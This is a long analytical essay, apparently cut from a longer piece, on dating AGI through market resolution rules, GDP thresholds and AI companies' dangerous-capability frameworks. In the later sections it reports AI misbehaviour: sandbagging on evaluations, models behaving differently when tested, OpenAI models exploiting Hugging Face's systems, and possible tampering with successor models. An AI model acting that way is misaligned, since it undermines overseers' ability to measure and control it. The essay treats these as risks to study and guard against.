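ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract on that question. The contract resolves to "yes" if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by 31 December 2026. The primary source is "official information from OpenAI and/or its official representative", but adjudicators will also use "a consensus of credible reporting". If somebody disputes the answer, token holders vote. On 3 June 2026, three months before the Astra briefing, the market put the chance at 12 percent, and total trading had reached about $78,000.

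Huang's post doesn't count because he doesn't represent OpenAI, but Brockman plainly does. A trader holding "yes" could argue that the company's president told reporters at a product launch that "we're there", and that the rules don't ask for a formal declaration. A trader holding "no" could reply that he gave a personal opinion, left the decision to others and passed up the chance to make it official.

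Credible reporting doesn't resolve this, because journalists interpreted the briefing differently. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) supports a "yes". Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI. Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI had not officially declared anything, and that Brockman had made a historical claim about a period that would become obvious only in retrospect. ClearMarket had given the contract a C for clarity in June, partly because the contract has several sources and no rule for conflicts between them.

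"No" seems the better reading, because the contract requires an announcement that OpenAI has created AGI. Fried reports the wording as "I think it might be about this model", which is a guess about how others will see the model. But token holders have surprised traders in easier cases, so nobody could have counted on a "no". It is unclear whether anyone formally proposed a "yes" after the briefing. A "no" can't become final until the end of the year, because OpenAI could still make a plainer announcement.

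Suppose Brockman's prediction comes true, and by 2029 nearly everybody dates AGI to September 2026. A question about when AGI came into existence would resolve retroactively to that month. The Polymarket contract would still have paid "no", unless OpenAI had announced AGI by the deadline. Without that announcement, a trader who bought "yes" because they understood Astra better than anyone else would have lost.

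Better wording can remove some of the doubt. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market listed by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not qualify. Brockman's remarks would have been less likely to qualify under this rule, although "AGI era" is not on its list of excluded phrases. At one point traders gave a 64 percent chance of such an announcement before 2029 and 73 percent before 2031.

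The title of that market is misleading because it refers to when a company will achieve AGI, while the rules depend on when the company says it has. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has the same mismatch. It resolves on an announcement by OpenAI, "verified from OpenAI", and once stood at 15 percent for before 2027 and 44 percent for before 2030. Readers who see only the title and the price will probably take 44 percent as a forecast about technology. As such a forecast, it could be far too low if OpenAI had reasons to avoid claiming AGI, or far too high if the claim helped the company sell shares.

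Metaculus avoided the confusion by asking whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Because the question was explicitly about a claim, it resolved no for its 121 forecasters without any argument over what GPT-5 could do. For the same reason, the answer reveals almost nothing about GPT-5. The question was also easy to resolve partly because OpenAI made no such claim. The same question about Astra would have depended on whether the company president's personal view counted as a claim by the company.

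Announcements are therefore easy to date only when a company speaks plainly, and OpenAI had little reason to. Brockman got the headlines by talking about an era, without having to defend a test result. One sentence from any OpenAI executive could also settle a contract in these markets. An employee who knew the wording of the next launch beforehand would have a large advantage over traders who had studied the model, because the contracts pay out based on the wording.

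## Could transformative AI be dated from its effects on the economy?

Several forecasting questions and bets now use economic growth as a test for transformative AI. Growth is an attractive test because government statisticians calculate it from surveys, tax records and trade data, and publish it on a fixed schedule, regardless of what companies say about AGI.

### Definitions by effect

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require a humanlike mind, so a system that was superb at designing experiments but poor at most other things could qualify.

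Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a lot to judgment, and added a more detailed version that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition. The second is to be able to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages in 2016. The third is for the AI technology to drive the transition itself, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might. Only the second could be settled soon after a developer finishes a system, because it depends only on what the system can do, while the other two can't be settled until the transition happens.

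Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison, and a Metaculus question by the user nostramus quotes her reasoning. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, so a similar acceleration would bring growth to 20 to 30 percent. Output would double in just under four years at 20 percent and in about two years and eight months at 30 percent.

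Cotra's definition requires the software to cause this acceleration "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth left out that condition and gave her definition as AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year. The omission changes the date at which AI counts as transformative, because the shorter definition requires the growth to actually occur. Under Cotra's wording, AI could be transformative while regulation and slow adoption held growth at 4 percent, although somebody would have to estimate how much growth full adoption would have produced.

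### A 30 percent year

Matthew Barnett's Manifold market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* resolves yes if gross world product (GWP) in some year before 2043 is more than 30 percent above the highest GWP recorded for any earlier year. The figures must be adjusted for inflation and can come from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. Traders at one point gave a yes resolution a 45 percent chance.

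Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If a war cut world output from 100 to 75 and output returned to 100 the next year, growth that year would be 33 percent, but output would be no higher than before the war.

The market's timing is flawed, however. It covers output in any year before 2043, but it also resolves to "no" unless such an increase "is recorded before 2043". The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) announced GDP figures for 2025 on 1 July 2026. On the same schedule, figures for 2042 would come out in July 2043, so a boom in 2042 would meet the first criterion but arguably fail the second. The IMF publishes estimates sooner, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it doesn't report inflation-adjusted world GDP in a common currency, so an adjudicator would have to use its growth rates instead.

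Barnett has bet on the same threshold with the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan staked $2,000 worth of S&P 500 shares at July 2023 prices against Barnett's $500 worth. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Caplan lost. In an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett would also win if world energy consumption rose 30 percent above its previous peak. Energy is a useful second measure because it needs no adjustment for inflation, though very efficient AI could raise output without using much more energy.

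These bets require growth but don't require AI to cause it. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* does require AI to be the cause, which is probably necessary for a single country. Ireland's statistics office reported 26 percent growth for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets there. A question about growth alone would have counted that. But deciding whether growth is "due to AI" again requires expert judgment, and the market's notes tell whoever resolves it to wait for a "reasonable attribution analysis". The problem is smaller for the whole world, since moving assets between countries doesn't raise the total and few causes besides AI could produce 30 percent growth in a year.

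### How growth figures are made

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. The early estimates are based on partial data, with past trends projected where data are missing (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*). Each September, an annual update brings in better sources. The 2026 update reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 for revision (BEA, 2026, *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*). About every five years, a comprehensive update also changes definitions and methods, and revises data from further back.

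Fixler and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so BEA judges its estimates by how much they later change. From 1999 to 2022, the first estimate of a quarter's annualized real growth (the growth if that quarter's pace lasted a year) differed from the latest estimate by an average of 1.21 percentage points. The upward and downward revisions canceled out.

The figures below show this process in recent quarters. They come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) and, for the latest revisions, Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

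| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | After the September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% (same release as the third) |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | Not yet out | Not applicable |

Estimates can also be published late. A government shutdown delayed the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 from 30 October to 23 December (BEA, 2025).

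World totals take longer because they depend on the countries that are slowest to report. The IMF updates its full database only twice a year, fills gaps with its staff's estimates, and warns that even figures it marks as "actual" may change. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put world growth at 3.3 percent for 2024 and 3.2 percent for 2025. In January, its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) raised the 2025 figure to 3.3 percent. By July the IMF's average for the two years was 3.5 percent, according to *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*, a Reuters report published by Nukta. Revisions this small would hardly affect whether growth was judged to have reached a 30 percent threshold, unless it came very close.

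### A threshold crossed in spring 2030

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed on a bet whose terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), explicitly cover revisions. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is 15 percent or more above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Caplan and Barnett's stakes imply the same break-even chance for their threshold.

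The bet settles as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors use the third estimate instead. Later revisions don't reopen the bet.

Suppose output per person peaks at $80,000 in the spring of 2029 and BEA's first estimate for the spring of 2030 is $92,160, an increase of 15.2 percent. The rest of this example is also invented, but it follows BEA's usual schedule.

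| Release | Months after the quarter ended | Growth over the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, July 2030 | 1 | 15.2% |
| Second estimate, August 2030 | 2 | 14.9% |
| Third estimate, September 2030 | 3 | 15.1% |
| Annual update, September 2031 | 15 | 14.7% |
| Annual update, September 2032 | 27 | 15.1% |
| Annual update, September 2033 | 39 | 15.3% |

MacAskill's side wins in September 2030. A cautious statistician would wait until the third annual update, 39 months after the quarter ended, because BEA doesn't usually change a figure after that until the next comprehensive update. In September 2031 the threshold would seem not to have been crossed.

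A larger margin would shorten the wait. Fixler and colleagues found that revisions to quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Growth over a year is roughly the average of four quarterly rates, so if revisions to different quarters were independent, revisions to annual growth would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A statistician who wanted a margin of two standard deviations could accept a first estimate of about 16.6 percent after one month. That margin is probably too small for a period of explosive growth, since revisions were unusually large during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the economy also changed very quickly.

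Even prompt confirmation would give the date when growth crossed the threshold, which could be after the technology arrived. Growth over the year to spring 2030 includes growth from 2029, and the AI system behind it might have come out in 2028. Averaging over more years adds to the delay. If growth jumped permanently from 3 to 10 percent, the average in Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) could take five years to pass 6 percent.

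### Dating the industrial revolution

After more than a century of study, historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began and how fast the economy grew. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures in the early 1880s made the term standard in English, dated it from about 1760. T. S. Ashton's textbook dated it to 1760–1830. Walt Rostow, an economist who looked for a sudden "take-off" into growth, put Britain's between 1783 and 1802.

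Estimates of the growth rates have changed even more than the dates. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1801 to 1831. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts reduced this to about 0.5 percent. Much of the difference came from cotton, which grew very fast while many other trades changed slowly. Earlier estimates had given cotton too much weight in the economy. With the lower figures, growth rises gradually, and Rostow's sudden take-off mostly disappears.

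These revisions came more than 150 years after the events, and there are no monthly data for 1790 like those the recession committee uses. Historians have to reconstruct output from scattered records and decide how much each industry mattered. Cotra's tenfold acceleration depends on estimates of world output before 1700, when nobody was measuring it, so it is a rough guide at best. The industrial revolution would also have fallen far short of a 20 percent threshold. Annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and the change was enormous because that growth continued for decades.

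### Electricity and computers

New technologies have usually reached factories and offices long before they raised productivity, or output per hour of work. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and reached about half only around 1920. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

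Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up only after 1995, rising from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent for the next decade.

AI could spread faster than electric motors did, since it reaches people through computers and networks they already have. But companies still need to reorganize work around it, which was the slow part of adopting electric motors.

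### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conclude from this kind of history that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences for businesses, policymakers or safety. They argue that the atomic bomb made sense as a goal because everyone could see when it worked and its effects were immediate, and that neither will be true of AGI.

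People care about AGI because of its expected effects but need to define it by the system's properties, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the two are only weakly connected. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, therefore describes the state of the world as much as the machine. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful.

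They then argue that the effects will take decades, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments have to change laws. A slow sector can also hold back the rest of the economy. So when a developer releases a system, nobody can yet know whether it will transform anything, and people can meaningfully call it AGI only in retrospect.

They respond to the worry that AGI could be immediately dangerous by distinguishing capability from power. A capable system gains power, they argue, only if people give it access to tools, money or authority, which people can decide not to do. They also doubt that AI improving itself would quickly change this, because AI research has bottlenecks, including computing power, cost and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas.

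There is good evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about economic diffusion. Their argument about power is weaker, because it assumes that the people who control a capable system will be careful with it. One malicious user is enough to misuse a model that can help build a biological weapon, so waiting for the model to affect GDP would make no sense. Kapoor and Narayanan have a good case against treating the label "AGI" as a trigger, but it doesn't extend to specific dangerous abilities, which a developer has to act on before economic output changes.

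### Could the effects be abrupt?

AI research may be an exception to slow diffusion. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers to reorganize. If each model sped up work on the next, AI abilities could improve greatly before most businesses had adapted to the first. In the passage Caplan quotes, Barnett adds that software is cheap to copy, so a workforce of AI systems could grow much faster than a human population and keep improving as it grew.

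Caplan replies that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that no technology can double world output while builders wait a decade for permits. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a related limit. Developers of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to let them fail in real conditions to learn from their failures, which takes time and willing users. This limit applies less to AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

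Kapoor and Narayanan allow that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. They don't use AGI as the warning because AI could reach either AGI or self-improvement without the other. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to use economic growth. If AI research accelerated sharply, the first evidence would be inside AI companies, and the acceleration would appear in GDP mainly as their spending on chips and electricity. AI-enabled surveillance could also meet Karnofsky's definition without raising output, and a catastrophe that met it would lower output.

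### Growth in 2025 and 2026

AI already affects US growth figures, mostly through spending to build it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4 percent, while home building fell by 3.3 percent as data centers crowded it out.

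This spending enters GDP when companies buy the equipment, whether or not the AI that runs on it ever raises productivity. An imported chip counts as investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP on balance. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, shows that demand from private US buyers grew at 5.8 percent in that quarter, while GDP grew at 4.3 percent. In forecasts based on early fourth-quarter data, both slowed to 2.9 percent.

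The four quarterly rates through September 2026 imply that output grew about 2.3 percent over the year. Output per hour could have grown faster than that only if Americans worked fewer hours in total, so its growth was not obviously faster than in the decade after 1995. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in mid-November, which is hard to reconcile with AI having replaced a large share of workers. AI could still be able to do much of their work, though, if employers have not yet adopted it or if people who lose tasks to AI move to other tasks.

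Growth is not close to any proposed threshold. MacAskill's side needs growth more than six times as fast as last year's. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecasts world growth of 3.0 percent in 2026, a tenth of Barnett's threshold. According to the update, demand for AI is lifting countries that supply the technology, while war is holding back countries that import energy. AI could therefore be adding to world growth even in a year when growth slows.

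Forecasters don't treat transformative AI and explosive growth as the same event either. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), they at one point gave a 58 percent chance of at least one year of 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Longterm Wiki's copy of the site's February 2026 forecasts has a median of May 2040 for transformative AI and October 2059 for world output first exceeding its previous peak by 30 percent. Different people answered the two questions, but the 19-year gap is too large to be explained by delays in economic statistics.

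## How do AI companies decide that a dangerous capability level has been reached?

A dangerous model would show up in growth statistics only long after somebody had misused it, so the companies that build the most capable models have written their own rules for recognizing danger earlier. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under all three sets of rules, the company that wants to sell a model also tests it and decides whether it has reached a dangerous capability level.

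### Levels, tests and judges

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for help with known biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is help that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI.

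Comparing each new model with a fixed point in the past makes sense, because each may help only slightly more than the one before. But none of the three documents defines "significantly" or "meaningful" numerically, so someone has to judge whether a test result is bad enough to count.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model. Staff test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best supporting software they have, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has reached the level, that it hasn't, or that the question needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to extract dangerous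 help.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical capability levels. The safety margin is wide enough that the alert goes off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then analyzes the model more closely and draws up a response plan. If the analysts find that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to adjust the alert threshold.

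Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report must include Anthropic's view on whether its models have crossed each threshold.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
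|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
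| When testing is due | For each Risk Report, and when a significantly more capable model comes out | Before each release that could plausibly reach a new level | Before a new model's first outside release, and after a substantial gain in ability |
| What follows | Protections at least as strong as today's for known weapons; a published plan for higher levels | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, a structured safety argument and tighter security |

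The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The other two companies at least name the people who decide, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without it.

### Ruling a level out

Anthropic's original policy relied on tests chosen in advance. If a model passed them, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reversed the burden of proof and required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" each threshold. It explained that preset tests might miss new risks, or that a model might pass them well before it was dangerous.

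The change in the question matters because the evidence is nearly always uncertain. Suppose a safety board's estimate of the probability that a model has reached a dangerous level rises as the company develops the model further. A board that waits for proof might act at 95 percent, while one that requires the level to be ruled out might act at 5 percent. The second board wouldn't wait for the estimate to climb from 5 to 95 percent, so it could act several models earlier. No company has published figures like these, but the change has roughly this effect.

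Anthropic first acted on the new standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters that block help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For every earlier model, Anthropic had ruled out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

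Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card for Opus 4, the technical report published with the model, participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. Scores were about 2.5 times higher with the model, below the fivefold improvement that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

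That is less reassuring once the margins are included. With both at their extremes, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3 times (50/38) or as large as about 6.3 times (76/12). These bounds are crude, since both averages are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. The trial hadn't shown a fivefold improvement, but it couldn't comfortably exclude one either. Anthropic could therefore have kept waiting under the old question but had to act under the new one.

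OpenAI reached a similar position. In June 2025 it announced preparations for models near its High level in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer, as having reached that level. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, again because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

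Google's early warnings are more modest. An alert means that a model is getting close to the critical level, so Google can issue one while maintaining that the model is below that level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had crossed the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

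Asking the new question would have put safeguards in place months earlier at the invented company whose model finished training on 10 March 2027. Suppose that after quick automated tests on 24 March, the board could not rule out that the model could give real help with a weapon. If the safeguards still took 91 days to build, they would have gone live on 23 June instead of 1 November, and the model would have run without them for 105 days instead of 236. If the board had also stopped staff from using the model until the safeguards were ready, it would have run without them for only 14 days. The trials with volunteers could have continued, but nothing urgent would have depended on them.

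### Astra's 25 days

The clearest test of a precautionary rule came in August 2026, while OpenAI was still developing GPT-6 Astra. After a few days of strong test results, OpenAI's staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical cybersecurity level. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

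OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI took these further measures partly in response to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

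On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had confirmed that Astra met the Critical level. A company that waited for this result would have started 25 days later. The delay would have covered much of the time left before Astra's launch, when staff were using the model heavily.

The episode also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but doesn't specify them. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August the update was still only planned. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, so OpenAI seems to have treated those controls as the missing standard. That may have been sensible, but outsiders had no earlier document to check the controls against.

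### Whether a precautionary date means anything

A forecaster could fairly object that a declaration made on these terms is weak evidence of when a model became dangerous. It marks the day the company could no longer show that the model lacked the capability, which depends on the company's tests as well as its model. If two honest companies have identical models, the one with the worse tests declares first. A company with only a multiple-choice exam could declare months before one that had paid for a long laboratory study.

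The rating also stops distinguishing between a company's successive flagship models, because a company that can't rule out a level for one model can rarely rule it out for a more capable successor. And the wording lets a company take credit for caution without admitting that it has built something dangerous.

The declaration on 22 May 2025 was meant to start safeguards early enough, and an approximate date serves that purpose as well as an exact one. I would not want a historian to use it as the date when AI could first help a novice build a weapon. The date's imprecision is a much stronger objection to treating the rating as a measurement.

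The Astra case suggests that a company can provide some of both. OpenAI gave the date it lost confidence that the model was safe and the date it concluded that the model wasn't. Neither is an occurrence date, since Astra must have acquired the skill before the tests detected it. None of the three frameworks requires a company to estimate later when a model acquired a skill.

### Why companies still recognize danger late

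Reversing the burden of proof helps only if a company tests the right model, early enough, with tests that can still tell it something.

Tests often saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right, before they can show whether a model has a dangerous capability. A model can answer every question on a virology exam and still be unable to guide a beginner through a failed experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for autonomous AI research. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better supporting software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey was useful, but the opinions of 16 of the company's own employees are weak grounds for ruling out a capability. A laboratory trial provides stronger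 evidence but takes much longer.

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out everything a model can do, causes delay that is harder to notice. On one test of speeding up code, Opus 4.6 made a program 427 times faster with an experimental setup, more than double its result with the standard one. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows the same problem. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may find better methods after release. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the framework, OpenAI staff who suspect this should find a way around it or assume a conservatively high result.

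The largest gap in testing may be between training and release. For a long time, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company developing it, for example by tampering with its successor. Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

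The frameworks only partly close this gap. Google requires safeguards against misuse for external releases but considers ordinary background checks and access limits enough for its own staff. At its High level in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, though it requires security controls earlier. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. No deadline applies to making that determination, so the rule limits the delay after recognition but not the recognition lag.

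Some capability levels are defined by effects that appear only after a model has been in use. Google's first level for AI research requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than before. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can be met in two ways. One, which the company labels a lagging indicator, requires improvements the size of a whole model generation to arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. By then, a model capable of recursive self-improvement would already have been at work for several months. The other, a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI could identify sooner but would find harder to define.

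Anthropic has conceded that the same threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold, because two years of progress (9 × 9) fit into one. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

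OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation, although OpenAI admits that it can't yet match that rigor. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. If developers follow such rules, they will at least consider a model's dangers while it is still in training.

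### Companies rewriting their own triggers

Companies can also easily revise a threshold, or the consequences of reaching it, shortly before a model gets there. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasonably explained that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people getting past the filters, which a few employees capable of stealing the model would not much affect.

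OpenAI's April 2025 revision went further. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing High-risk models with suitable safeguards. It might even consider releasing a Critical-risk model if a competitor had already released something similar. The new framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, called the new structure more sensible but the commitment weak, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

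Anthropic made its largest policy change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version keeps the thresholds but recommends the safeguards at each one to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt the full set on its own. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises delays in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

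The argument about competitors has some merit, but it weakens the link between recognizing a dangerous capability level and acting on it. A company can now declare on time that it has reached the level, describe the danger accurately, and continue anyway. This may also make declaring easier, since a declaration has fewer consequences for the company.

Google has moved partly in the other direction. In September 2025 it sharpened its critical levels to focus on the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added tracked levels for significant but less severe harm. One tracked level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Being unable to rule out a risk, which began as a way of applying a threshold, is now part of how this one is defined.

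### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that writes, applies and rewrites its own rules is hard to trust without an outside check. Anthropic's policy requires full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request a review at other times. In its framework, OpenAI promises to have a model's abilities tested independently when it thinks this is warranted and "when available and feasible".

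In September 2026 several leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had received such access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

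OpenAI's program, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work on an agreed set of questions. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). A Transluce team will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

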